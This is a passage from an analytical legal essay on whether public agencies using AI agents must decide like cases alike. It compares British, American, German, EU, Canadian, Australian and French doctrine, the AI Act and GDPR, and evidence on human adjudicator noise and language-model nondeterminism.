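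A published policy can help someone who did not know about it when the decision was made. In 2012 a student, Mr Mandalia, applied to extend his visa and had to show that he had held at least £5,400 for 28 days. His bank statement covered only the last 22. Caseworkers had an official instruction to ask for missing statements before refusing such applications, but the caseworker refused his without asking. Mr Mandalia learned of the instruction only after the refusal, so he could hardly be said to have expected anything from it.

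In *Mandalia v Home Secretary* (2015), the UK Supreme Court treated the duty to follow policy as a principle in its own right. An authority must apply its policy to each person, even one who did not know about the policy, unless it has good reason not to. The court interpreted the Home Office's policy instruction for itself and rejected the department's narrow reading. It quashed the refusal of Mandalia's application so that officials could decide the application again.

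Ms A's waiver is not a policy, but the principle may extend somewhat beyond written documents. The judgment quotes an earlier formulation that covers a "practice which represents how it proposes to act" as well as a promise. Many similar waivers might amount to such a practice, but the public can probably infer little from a single one about how the agency proposes to act.

### When the only argument is somebody else's case

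The closest British parallel to Mr B's complaint concerned penalties in a competition investigation. The Office of Fair Trading (OFT) had reached early settlements with several companies, including the tobacco company Gallaher. Another, TM Retail, asked what would happen if it did not appeal but a different company appealed and won. The OFT assured TM Retail that it would share the benefit. Six companies later appealed and won, and the OFT repaid TM Retail's penalty with a contribution to interest. Gallaher, which had not appealed either, asked for the same treatment.

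According to Monckton Chambers' *Gallaher v CMA Case Note* (2018), the first judge refused to order repayment, reasoning that public bodies should generally not repeat a mistake at public expense. The Court of Appeal then ordered repayment with interest and costs, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The UK Supreme Court's summary of its 2018 judgment states that domestic administrative law has no distinct principle of equal treatment, and that consistency is "generally desirable" but not an absolute rule. The OFT had a rational ground for treating the two companies differently, because TM Retail had relied on an assurance and Gallaher had knowingly taken the risk of not appealing.

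Carter, in *Public and regulatory*, reads the judgment as treating consistency as part of rational behaviour, so an authority still needs a valid reason to treat similar cases differently. But the authority now decides whether its reason is good enough, and a court intervenes only if that view is irrational. Unequal treatment with no reason would still be open to challenge, but a plausible reason will often succeed.

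Planning law imposes a more definite duty to consider past decisions. When a council refuses permission to build, the applicant can appeal to a planning inspector. In *North Wiltshire District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that an earlier appeal decision can be a relevant consideration for the next inspector. Lord Justice Mann said inspectors should ask whether deciding the new case in a certain way necessarily means agreeing or disagreeing with some critical aspect of the earlier decision. They remain free to disagree, but they must weigh the earlier decision and give reasons for departing from it. A difference of taste about a building's appearance may need only a short explanation, while other disagreements need a long one.

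The test avoids vague arguments about whether two cases are similar overall. Refusing Mr B necessarily contradicts the view taken in March that this income and this debt amount to hardship. If his file had shown large savings, a refusal would have been consistent with Ms A's decision.

Canada applies a similar duty across administrative law. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that past decisions do not bind administrative bodies as precedents bind courts. But people are entitled to expect that like cases will generally be treated alike, and that the result will not depend merely on which official decides. A body that departs from a long-standing practice or an established line of its own decisions must justify the departure in its reasons, or the decision is unreasonable. The court suggested training, checklists and internal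 discussion as ways to reduce conflicts between decisions before they reach a judge.

Mr B's refusal fits the Canadian concern well, since the only known difference between him and Ms A is which version of the model processed the file. The number of cases again weakens his argument, because the burden of justification arises only when there is an established practice, and he knows of just one waiver.

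### How German law turns practice into a right

When a statute gives a German authority discretion, the authority can become bound by its own settled practice. Courts derive this principle, called *Selbstbindung der Verwaltung* (the administration's self-binding), from Article 3(1) of the constitution, the Basic Law, which makes everyone equal before the law. Authorities usually issue internal guidelines so that their officials use discretion uniformly, and these guidelines normally give citizens no rights by themselves. But once officials follow a settled practice, an authority that departs from it without an objective reason treats the next person unequally, and that person can rely on Article 3(1).

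A public body is bound by its actual practice rather than by the wording of its guidelines. If a guideline set an income limit for waivers but officials had long ignored small excesses, an applicant slightly over the limit could rely on that practice. German courts have also protected the first applicants under a new guideline, on the theory that the guideline shows what the practice will be.

The authority can still treat an unusual case differently. It can also change its practice for the future if it has objective reasons and applies the new approach to everyone, not just to one person.

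A German court that finds a misuse of discretion normally orders the authority to decide again in line with the court's view of the law. But if equal treatment leaves only one lawful outcome, lawyers say the discretion has shrunk to zero, and the court can order the authority to grant what the claimant asked for.

### No claim to a repeated illegality

In Germany, settled practice gives no rights if it was unlawful, a principle known as *keine Gleichheit im Unrecht* (no equality in wrongdoing). Article 20(3) of the Basic Law binds the executive to statute and law. If unlawful practice created rights, officials could in effect repeal a statute by misapplying it in enough cases. For example, if the law had excluded people with savings from waivers and Ms A had savings, her waiver would not entitle Mr B to one.

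The Court of Justice of the European Union reached the same result in *Agencja Wydawnicza Technopol v OHIM* (2011), case C-51/10 P. Technopol, a Polish publisher, wanted to register the number 1000 as a trade mark for publications that included puzzle magazines. The EU's trade mark office refused because readers could take the number as a description of the contents. Technopol pointed to other numbers the office had registered, but lost. The court held that equal treatment and sound administration require the office to take its earlier decisions into account and to consider "with especial care" whether to decide the same way. However, the office must examine each application fully on its own facts, and an applicant cannot demand an identical decision by relying on a possibly unlawful act that benefited someone else.

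A German authority that finds a street full of unlawful buildings may deal with them one after another, but it may not arbitrarily single out one owner and leave the others alone. Although owners have no right to an unlawful building, they are entitled to have the authority choose its targets on some objective basis.

German and British law differ on which past decisions count as wrongs that nobody can require an agency to repeat. In Germany the decision must have been unlawful, while British judges have used a looser standard. In the Gallaher case, Lord Sumption called the assurance to TM Retail a mistake because it conflicted with the OFT's own policy and with the purpose of the settlement scheme, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary. Lord Briggs added that when an authority can avoid repeating a mistake only by treating people less equally, it may choose which to do, within the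 limits of law and rationality.

The looser idea is risky for claimants like Mr B, because an agency that regrets a lawful but generous waiver can call it a mistake and use that label as its reason to go back on it. Mr B should at least be able to ask what was wrong with the waiver.

### The rule against fettering discretion

Public bodies can also break the law by being too consistent. When a legislature gives an agency discretion, the agency may not "fetter" it, as British lawyers say, by binding itself so tightly that it stops exercising judgment. The classic case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The government had discretion to pay grants towards industrial equipment and refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, upheld the refusal.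 It held that an authority that handles many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it resembles a rule, provided it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

The duty to follow policy is compatible with the ban on fettering, though the two can look contradictory. Luo (2025) explains in *Security, the Sussexes and Sir Geoffrey's Judgments on the Duty to Follow* that a duty to follow a policy can arise only if the policy leaves enough flexibility to avoid fettering the decision-maker. In the visa case, the UK Supreme Court found ample flexibility in the caseworkers' instruction. An authority may therefore treat someone differently if it has a good reason to depart from its policy, and its readiness to consider such reasons keeps the policy lawful.

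An Australian deportation dispute raised the dangers of both applying policy too rigidly and deciding cases inconsistently. The immigration minister ordered the deportation of John Drake, an American with a drugs conviction. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could remake such decisions, upheld the order. The Federal Court sent the case back because the tribunal appeared to have applied the minister's policy on criminal deportation without making an independent assessment. At the second hearing, *Re Drake and Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs (No 2)* (1979), Justice Brennan was concerned that results would vary if each tribunal member applied personal views about deportation. He wrote, "Inconsistency is not merely inelegant: it brings the process of deciding into disrepute".

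Brennan decided that the tribunal would ordinarily apply a lawful ministerial policy, unless doing so would tend to produce an unjust decision in the particular case. The tribunal imposed this restraint on itself and remained free to depart from the policy for good reason. He then upheld the deportation. Australian courts are less willing to hold the government to a past position. In *Attorney-General (NSW) v Quin* (1990), the High Court declined to make a state government apply its former policy to a magistrate who sought reappointment.

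American agencies have more room to replace individual judgment with rules. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the Social Security Administration to use a published grid based on age, education, work experience and physical capacity to determine whether suitable jobs existed for a claimant. The statute required individual decisions about disability, but the agency did not have to prove again in each case what jobs existed. Claimants could still show that the grid did not fit them.

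Under the British rule, strict binding of an AI agent would probably be unlawful unless the legislature had authorised it. If the agency told its agent to copy the outcome of the most similar past case and ignore everything else, a claimant who wrote that she was caring for a dying parent, a circumstance in none of the past cases, would get no answer to her point. Mr B wants the agency to follow its past decisions, but the rule matters most to people whose precedents are unfavourable, because they need the agency to consider new arguments.

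### The systems compared

The United Kingdom has three rows here because a promise, a policy and an earlier decision have different legal effects there.

| System | What binds | How strongly | What justifies a departure | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An existing agency position, or a decision that the agency designates as a precedent | The agency must acknowledge and explain a change; its lower-level adjudicators must follow designated precedents | Good reasons, given at the time, that take account of serious reliance | The court sends the matter back |
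| United Kingdom: promise | A clear promise, usually to one person or a small group | Strongly; the court weighs fairness for itself | An overriding public interest | The court can hold the authority to its promise |
| United Kingdom: policy | A lawful policy that leaves room for exceptions | As a presumption | A good reason | The court quashes the decision and the authority decides again |
| United Kingdom: earlier decision | A relevantly similar case | Weakly in general; planning inspectors must explain disagreement | A rational ground for the difference | The court quashes the decision and the authority decides again |
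| Germany | A settled and lawful practice | As a constitutional right to equal treatment | An objective difference, or a change of practice for everyone | An order to decide again or, if only one outcome is lawful, to grant the claim |
| European Union | Earlier lawful decisions on similar applications | The institution must consider them with special care | The facts of the new case, or the illegality of the earlier decision | The court annuls the decision |
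| Canada | A long-standing practice or established line of decisions | The body has the burden of justifying a departure | Adequate reasons in the decision itself | The court usually sends the matter back |
| Australia | A lawful ministerial policy, before a review tribunal | The tribunal ordinarily applies it | Injustice in the particular case | The tribunal can substitute its own decision |

### Mr B before an American and a German court

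Suppose thirty people in Ms A's position received lawful waivers before the June update, and Mr B is the first to be refused one. His refusal letter states only that repayment would not cause him hardship.

In an American court, Mr B must first show that the agency had a position to depart from. Its lawyers would say that it has no designated precedents and never adopted a policy on files like his. They could add that the waivers were low-level decisions, and that the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Vernal Enterprises v. FCC* (2004) that staff actions do not bind an agency that has not endorsed them. Mr B could answer that thirty identical outcomes amount to a practice, though a much newer one than the car dealers relied on in *Encino*. He could also cite *Independent Petroleum Association of America v. Babbitt* (1996), where the same court required an agency to treat similar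 cases similarly unless it can give a legitimate reason for the difference.

He would have a fair chance of winning on the current letter, because it contains no such reason. But he would win only a new decision, and the agency could then refuse him again, explaining that people with his income can usually pay in instalments. That reason need not be better than the one behind the waivers. He also cannot show that he relied on the waivers, since he learned of Ms A's case only after the agency refused him.

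A German court would begin with the thirty waivers, which are good evidence of a settled practice. The authority has pointed to no relevant difference in Mr B's file, so the court could well conclude that only a waiver would treat him equally and order the authority to grant one. The point about instalments would not justify the refusal if the authority raised it against him alone, because it applies equally to the other thirty. To rely on it, the authority would have to adopt it as its new practice, for objective reasons, and apply it to everybody from then on. A model update alone would probably not count as adopting a new practice.

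The two countries differ less if Mr B can cite only Ms A's waiver. One case would hardly establish a practice in Germany, so he would probably have to argue there too that the authority had not used its discretion properly. He might get a new decision but could not count on a waiver.

Legal systems also differ in how well they protect Ms A's waiver. An agency can make two people equal by taking away what the luckier one received, if the rules on finality allow it. The US Social Security regulations let officials reopen an initial determination for any reason within twelve months, so an agency with that power could revisit her March waiver in June. German social law allows an authority to revoke a lawful favourable decision only on narrow grounds, so a German authority would find it much harder to answer Mr B's complaint by revoking Ms A's waiver.

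## What does the law add when software makes the decision?

Mr B could use most of the doctrines on consistency just as well if a caseworker had refused him. Some newer rules apply only when software takes part in a decision, but they mostly limit what an agency may automate and require it to explain what it did, so they help him indirectly, if at all.

### The French rule on algorithms that revise themselves

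In 2018 the French parliament allowed public authorities to make individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. Senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which can review a statute before it takes effect. They argued that authorities would stop using their own judgment on individual cases. They also worried that self-learning algorithms might revise the rules they apply, so that an authority would no longer know which rules had been used in a decision and could not publish them.

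The Council upheld the law in decision 2018-765 DC. It reasoned that the law lets an algorithm assess a person's situation only under rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance, so the authority does not give up its power to make rules. The authority must also be able to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them, which requires control over the algorithm and how it changes. The Council therefore concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation may not be the sole basis of an individual decision.

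The ban therefore rests on the duty to explain and not on equal treatment, but it would still prevent some of the inconsistency that Mr B complains about. How much it would prevent depends on what counts as revising a rule, which the Council did not spell out. The ban clearly covers an agent that retrains itself every night on its own decisions, unless an official approves each new version. It probably also covers an agent with a memory. Suppose that after Ms A's case the agent writes a note that rent above half of income amounts to hardship, and loads the note in every later case. It has then made a rule that nobody approved, even though the model has not changed.

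A precedent store is a harder case. Adding Ms A's waiver to the store does not change the agent's instructions, and the agency could say that its rule has always been to follow similar cases. But if waivers accumulate in the store, the level of hardship needed to get one may gradually fall without anyone deciding that it should. An agency could avoid this by having an official approve each case before it enters the store, much as some American agencies select which appeal decisions count as precedents.

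Even an agent that never learns might fail the French test. An instruction to "waive recovery where repayment would cause hardship" leaves most of the criteria to the model, so it is doubtful that the authority has defined them in advance. The law also excluded health data from decisions based solely on an algorithm, and people who plead hardship often mention illness. If a claimant appeals within the administration, the authority must decide again without relying solely on the algorithm. These limits do not stop an agent from learning from its own cases if it only drafts decisions and an official really makes them.

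### Keeping software away from discretion

German law takes a different approach and restricts the kind of decision that an authority may automate. Under section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, whose wording appears in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. (A margin of assessment is a range of judgment that the courts review only in part.)

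Parliament amended the act in July 2026 but left this section unchanged. *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) changes the rules on matters such as electronic communication and early public participation. The federal government was aiming to put another reform of the act before the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026).

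An authority binds itself through its practice only where it has discretion, and Section 35a rules out full automation in those cases. If a system decides only cases with one lawful answer and gives two different answers on the same facts, one of them is wrong, and the person who received it can challenge it without referring to anyone else's case. Disputes like Mr B's would then arise only where an official decides with the help of AI.

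An authority might try to get around the section by arguing that software may take over when settled practice has left only one lawful outcome, because no discretion remains. The argument is weak because somebody first has to judge whether the new case is an ordinary one, and that judgment is part of the discretion.

Mr B's case would come under a different German statute, because social benefits have a separate procedural code. Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it doesn't mention discretion. The authority must still consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automated procedure would otherwise miss. A plea of hardship looks like a good reason to involve an official.

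The German restriction may be loosening. In July 2026, the Bavarian government introduced a bill, *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026), that would let authorities in the state fully automate decisions and use AI in their procedures, subject to other legal requirements. Its wording makes no exception for discretionary decisions. The explanatory notes cite existing safeguards, including a duty to check automatic systems regularly for objectivity. If the Bavarian wording became law and software began to exercise discretion, the constitutional right to equal treatment would apply directly to patterns in a model's output. In Austria, a ministerial draft from March 2026 would create a legal basis for fully automated written decisions (oesterreich.gv.at, 2026).

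English law has no equivalent of section 35a, but the rule against fettering discretion could have a similar effect. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) suggests that it may be unlawful to automate a discretionary power without oversight by the person who holds it. AI might then only assist, for example by flagging files for an official to examine. His main worry is that automated systems apply rigid criteria uniformly and miss the unusual case. This worry fits hand-coded software better than a language model, which can read a letter about a dying parent and respond to it. With a language model, there is more reason to worry about unexplained variation.

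Sales also sees an advantage in automation, because in areas such as welfare an automated system could check a decision against all past ones, which no human official could do. He wants courts to bear in mind that such systems can help an authority apply its policy consistently.

### What European law requires of the records

Comparing two decisions requires records of both, and the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, adds to the law on this point. It treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An agent that decides whether to recover an overpayment is probably high-risk under this rule.

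High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the company that provides the system and the authority that uses it must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides differently. If Mr B complains in June about a waiver granted in March, the log should still exist, but it may be gone if he doesn't find out about Ms A until November. The act also leaves open much of what a log must contain for a system like this one. A log that records only the time of each decision and the model version would show that different versions handled the two cases, but not why their outcomes differed.

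The provider must carry out a new conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. So a scheduled update that cut waivers from sixty in a hundred to forty-five might not be a substantial modification.

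The act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but only in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. When the law allows either a waiver or a refusal, an update can change the outcome for many people without making the system less accurate.

These duties were due to apply to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. Systems in use before the start date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

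The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives Mr B a way to contest the result but little help in proving that it was inconsistent. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A national statute can authorise such decisions if it protects the person's interests, typically through a right to human review. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. The court thought it could be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. That explanation would not help Mr B prove inconsistency, because his data match Ms A's and the difference lies in the model.

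### Can an agency give reasons for what a model did?

A reasoned departure would require the agency to explain why it is refusing Mr B a waiver after granting one to Ms A. A language model can easily write such an explanation, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the refusal. Arvind Salem, a legal research intern, compares this with pretext, where officials state one reason and act on another (*AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, The Regulatory Review, 2026).

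American courts set aside an agency's decision if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider or ignored an important aspect of the problem. Salem argues that an agency cannot know whether it has done either if it cannot tell what the model took into account. He also warns of systematic errors, citing an algorithm in Arkansas that reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Companies train commercial models partly on internet forums and comment sections, and licence terms often prevent the agency from seeing the training data.

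One could reply that people don't reliably know their own reasons either. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about quality, and none mentioned position. A caseworker who refuses a waiver late on a Friday may be just as wrong about why she refused it.

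Salem accepts that human officials are black boxes too. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency might weigh costs when they set air-quality standards, perhaps unconsciously, although the statute forbids it. Since courts cannot read officials' minds, they check whether the agency followed procedures that tend to produce reasoned decisions. Salem gives two arguments against extending this solution to AI. The first is that agencies can do without AI in a way that they cannot do without people. The second is that officials swear an oath and work under whistleblower protections and transparency laws that encourage honesty, whereas a model does not.

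The argument from institutions is the better of the two, because the other would count against almost any new tool. But it leaves out a way in which models are easier to check than people. Suppose Mr B's letter says he can afford instalments because he has 150 euros to spare each month. The agency can remove the spare income from a copy of his file and run it again several times. If the result is still a refusal, the stated reason probably made no difference. Nobody can run that test on a caseworker, who would remember the original file. But even if the test shows that the refusal depends on the spare income, it might also depend on something improper that the letter leaves out.

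Courts do not require an agency to disclose everything that influenced a decision, provided that the reason it gives is genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. But the Court also held that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency had other, unstated reasons.

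When a model produces the output, it is hard to say whose reason would have to be genuine. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) argues that in many cases the law should require humans to do the reasoning as well as sign the result. He discusses a Nevada plan to have generative AI draft rulings in unemployment benefit appeals, with a human referee reviewing each draft. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. It is difficult to see how a referee could examine a hearing transcript and the evidence in that time.

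Pasquale finds support in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a development on land that Aboriginal women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider representations from the public, and he had relied on a summary of some of them. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to what people had written, because a summary gave him only somebody else's view. By analogy, an official who reads only the agent's comparison of Mr B with Ms A has considered the agent's view of the cases rather than the cases themselves. The analogy is limited because the duty in *Tickner* came from a particular statute that named a minister. Pasquale also accepts automation without human reasoning for simple, low-stakes decisions such as fishing licences, but a decision about a 1,200-euro debt owed by someone who pleads hardship doesn't seem to fit that description.

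Australian law raises a more basic doubt about whether software makes decisions at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. The Federal Court of Australia held by a majority that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. On that reasoning, Ms A might have no valid waiver for Mr B to cite as a precedent. It would be strange if an agency could avoid being bound by its past actions because no official had thought about them. The dissenting judge warned that the majority's idea of a decision fits badly with the growth of automation.

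English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but where a duty exists, courts resist new reasons that appear only after a challenge. Sales thinks courts should do the same for automated decisions. Where the authority gave no reasons at the time, he would be somewhat more willing to accept later ones, because automated systems often cannot supply them immediately. He would still want courts to examine them carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot explain the outcome. This leniency makes less sense for language models, which can generate reasons at the time of the decision. If the agency asks the model in September why it refused Mr B in June, the model generates a new answer, possibly without any record of what happened in June.

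An agency can probably still depart from its past decisions if it gives a reason, so long as the reason is the agency's own. Suppose an authorised official decides in May that people who can repay in instalments should no longer receive waivers, records why, and changes the agent's instructions. The agency can then honestly give that reason in its refusal letter to Mr B without describing the model's workings, and he can check whether the agency applies it to other people. It would be much harder to defend an agent that devised a new ground for distinguishing Ms A's case each time someone cited it.

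### Is a model update a change of policy?

In Mr B's case the agency installed the June version, which refused people whom the March version would have helped, though nobody had adopted a new reason. No court appears to have decided whether an update like this is a change of policy that the agency must announce and justify, and Sales, Pasquale and Salem do not address the question. The answer has to be inferred from general doctrines and cases about other changes.

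The nearest case is *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), which concerns the Arkansas algorithm. Nurses had used their own judgment to set disabled people's hours of home care, until the state replaced that judgment with an algorithm's scores. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against using the new method on the people who had sued, because they were likely to show that the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. The case supports the view that a new way of calculating entitlements can be a new rule, even if the benefit itself stays the same on paper. But the department had deliberately replaced one method with another, whereas an agency that installs an update would say that its method has not changed.

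The update resembles a change of staff only weakly, although the agency could compare the two. When a caseworker retires and a stricter one takes over, some claimants will do worse, and nobody announces a new policy. But the new caseworker's colleagues and supervisors still apply the office's usual approach. After an update, that approach may disappear with the old version.

Whether the update amounts to a policy probably depends on the pattern of changes. If people whose rent took more than half their income used to receive waivers and now do not, the update has moved a threshold. An official who did the same thing by memo would plainly have changed the policy. If the changed cases have nothing in common, there is no new policy to announce, and no reason could justify the results, because the differences are arbitrary. An agency cannot tell which has happened from the overall number of waivers.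 It could grant sixty in a hundred both before and after an update, even though twenty people in each hundred would have had the opposite result under the other version.

An update that merely corrects mistakes, such as loans misread as savings, leaves the policy as it was, and the agency can say so.

Legal systems would probably differ in how they treat a moved threshold. The German and Canadian duties to justify a departure from settled practice would probably apply even though nobody intended the change. In France, if the agent decided alone, the authority has a duty to control how the algorithm changes. This suggests that an official should test and approve the new version before it is used, even if an outside company supplies it.

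The British case most useful to Mr B may be *Lumba* (2011). The Home Office had published one policy on detaining foreign prisoners while secretly applying a much harsher one, and the UK Supreme Court held this unlawful. A model that applied a stricter test of hardship than the agency's manual would have a similar effect on claimants, though no official would have intended it. The parallel fails if the manual sets no threshold, as in Mr B's case. Sales also notes that fairness may require an authority to hear from people before it departs from a policy that favours them. That would be hard to do before a model update if nobody had measured its effects.

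American law is the least certain. If a court accepted that the thirty waivers amounted to a policy, the agency would struggle to defend the change, because it could not show that it knew it was changing position. It could then either adopt the stricter threshold as its own and give reasons, though only for later decisions, or call the change a malfunction and reconsider the people it had refused.

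A duty to justify updates would not necessarily require a public announcement of each one. In the United States, federal agencies must generally invite public comment before they adopt a binding rule, but not before they issue a statement of policy. A department that updates its software every six to eight weeks could hardly hold a consultation for each release. It would be more practical to test each new version on old files and announce only the changes that moved a threshold.

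Mr B also has to find out that there was a change. He knows of one waiver, he cannot see other people's files, and in England he would normally have at most three months to bring a claim. Sales proposes that courts extend such time limits more readily for automated systems. Where there are signs of a systemic problem, Sales would also require the authority to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the individual case. Without a requirement of this kind, an agency that never compares its model versions is in a better legal position than one that does, because it has no record of the change for a claimant to find.

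## How often do officials and AI systems decide the same case differently?

The June update may have caused Mr B's refusal, as he believes, but the March version might have refused him on a different day, and two human caseworkers might have disagreed about his file. An agency that rejects AI agents will have people decide instead, so the agent's consistency has to be compared with that of human caseworkers.

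### How far apart human judges are

The United States has unusually good data on this question because its immigration courts generally assign asylum cases to judges at random within each court. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 of these judges. In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of asylum before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. Comparing applicants from a single country matters because nationality strongly affects who wins. Asylum officers, who decide cases at an earlier stage, also varied. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it in up to 68 per cent of cases.

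TRAC, a nonprofit that collects immigration court records, published more recent figures in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), which covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. In San Francisco, the strictest judge granted asylum in 4.8 per cent of cases and the most generous in 97.1 per cent. In New York, rates ranged from 2.6 to 92.4 per cent. The judges probably disagree less than these gaps suggest, because the figures cover applicants of all nationalities and some judges hear more cases from people in detention or without lawyers.

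TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94.1 per cent of asylum cases in June 2026. The government had dismissed many judges and appointed new ones, and 279 judges had left in under two years. But of the 130 experienced judges who decided cases throughout the fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters also denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by 33 percentage points on average.

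A system that refuses almost everyone will look consistent even if it decides at random. Suppose two judges each granted asylum at random to 38.2 per cent of applicants, the national rate in August 2024. They would disagree in about 47 per cent of cases. At the June 2026 grant rate of 5.5 per cent, they would disagree in only about 10 per cent. Any measure of consistency should therefore be reported with the overall grant rate.

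Social Security disability appeals are closer to the waiver case, since they involve benefits and a good deal of judgment. *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, models judges' decisions from 2007 to 2015, holding constant factors such as the claimant's age and impairment and the hearing office. It estimates that a typical claim's chance of success could still vary by as much as 46 percentage points from one judge to another, leaving out the strictest 5 per cent of judges and the most generous 5 per cent. Judges at opposite ends of that range would decide at least 46 in every hundred typical claims differently.

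Agency officials told GAO that this much variation was not surprising, given the complexity of the cases and the judges' discretion. The range narrowed by 5 points over the period, which they credited to training and quality checks. In *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) attribute the variation partly to loosely written policy and shortcuts that adjudicators develop under pressure. They note that researchers had documented wide disparities among these judges as early as 1978. Staff at the agency's appeals council used to write free-form notes on each case. The agency replaced these with an electronic questionnaire that follows a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision, and used the resulting data to give council members feedback on their consistency.

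### Differences between deciders and within one decider

Researchers call unwanted variation in judgment "noise". Some of it is between decision-makers, as when one caseworker is stricter than another, and the rest is within a single decision-maker, who may judge the same file differently on another day.

Suppose that, for files like Ms A's, one caseworker grants a waiver 90 per cent of the time and another does so 10 per cent of the time. If either caseworker decided the same file twice, having forgotten it in between, the two decisions would differ 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If each caseworker decided it once, their decisions would differ 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Replacing both caseworkers with one model version removes the noise between deciders but may increase the noise within a single decider. A model that grants a waiver 60 per cent of the time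 would give different answers on 48 per cent of pairs of runs, making it much less consistent than either caseworker alone.

Grant rates don't capture all of the disagreement between judges. Two judges who each grant half their cases would have the same grant rate even if they disagreed about every applicant.

Noise within one person is harder to measure, because people remember cases and researchers can rarely give them the same one twice. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, instead tested whether asylum judges' decisions depended on the decision they had made just before. Judges take cases from a queue, so the strength of one case should be almost unrelated to the strength of the next. The researchers also allowed for periods of stronger or weaker cases, using the grant rates of other judges in the same court. They estimated that a judge was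 up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant after granting asylum to the previous one. About 2 per cent of decisions would have gone the other way if the previous decision had been different.

Longer runs had a larger effect. Among judges who were neither very strict nor very generous, the chance of a grant was 5.5 percentage points lower after two grants than after two refusals, according to ABA Journal's *Gambler's fallacy affects immigration judges, study says*. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a streak is due to end, as when a gambler expects tails after three heads. Chen and colleagues think this explanation fits their evidence best, although they cannot rule out that an applicant looks weaker after a strong one. They found the same pattern among loan officers in an Indian experiment, where it reversed up to 9 per cent of decisions in one group. Paying the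 officers more for accuracy reduced the effect.

The effect was stronger when consecutive cases had similar characteristics. A judge who had just granted asylum to a similar person was therefore less likely to grant it again, which is the opposite of following precedent. Two per cent of decisions is small compared with the differences between judges, but it reflects only one source of inconsistency, and mood and fatigue may add to it.

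A language model that starts each file afresh has no previous case to react against, so it should not make this mistake, and its inconsistency has other causes.

### Why a model can vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice between tokens, yet a model often still produces different text from the same file.

Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, discusses this problem. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

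A model's scores come from a huge number of additions. To do them quickly, a chip splits a long sum into blocks, adds up each block and combines the results. If it splits the sum differently, it rounds at different points, and the score may change very slightly.

Rounding makes the results vary only if the way the chip splits the sums also varies. The main reason for the variation is that the number of other people using the system keeps changing. Many engineers believed that the cause was the unpredictable order in which parts of the chip, working at the same time, finish. But according to the post that Willison (2025) quotes, a typical pass through a language model usually contains no step whose result depends on that order.

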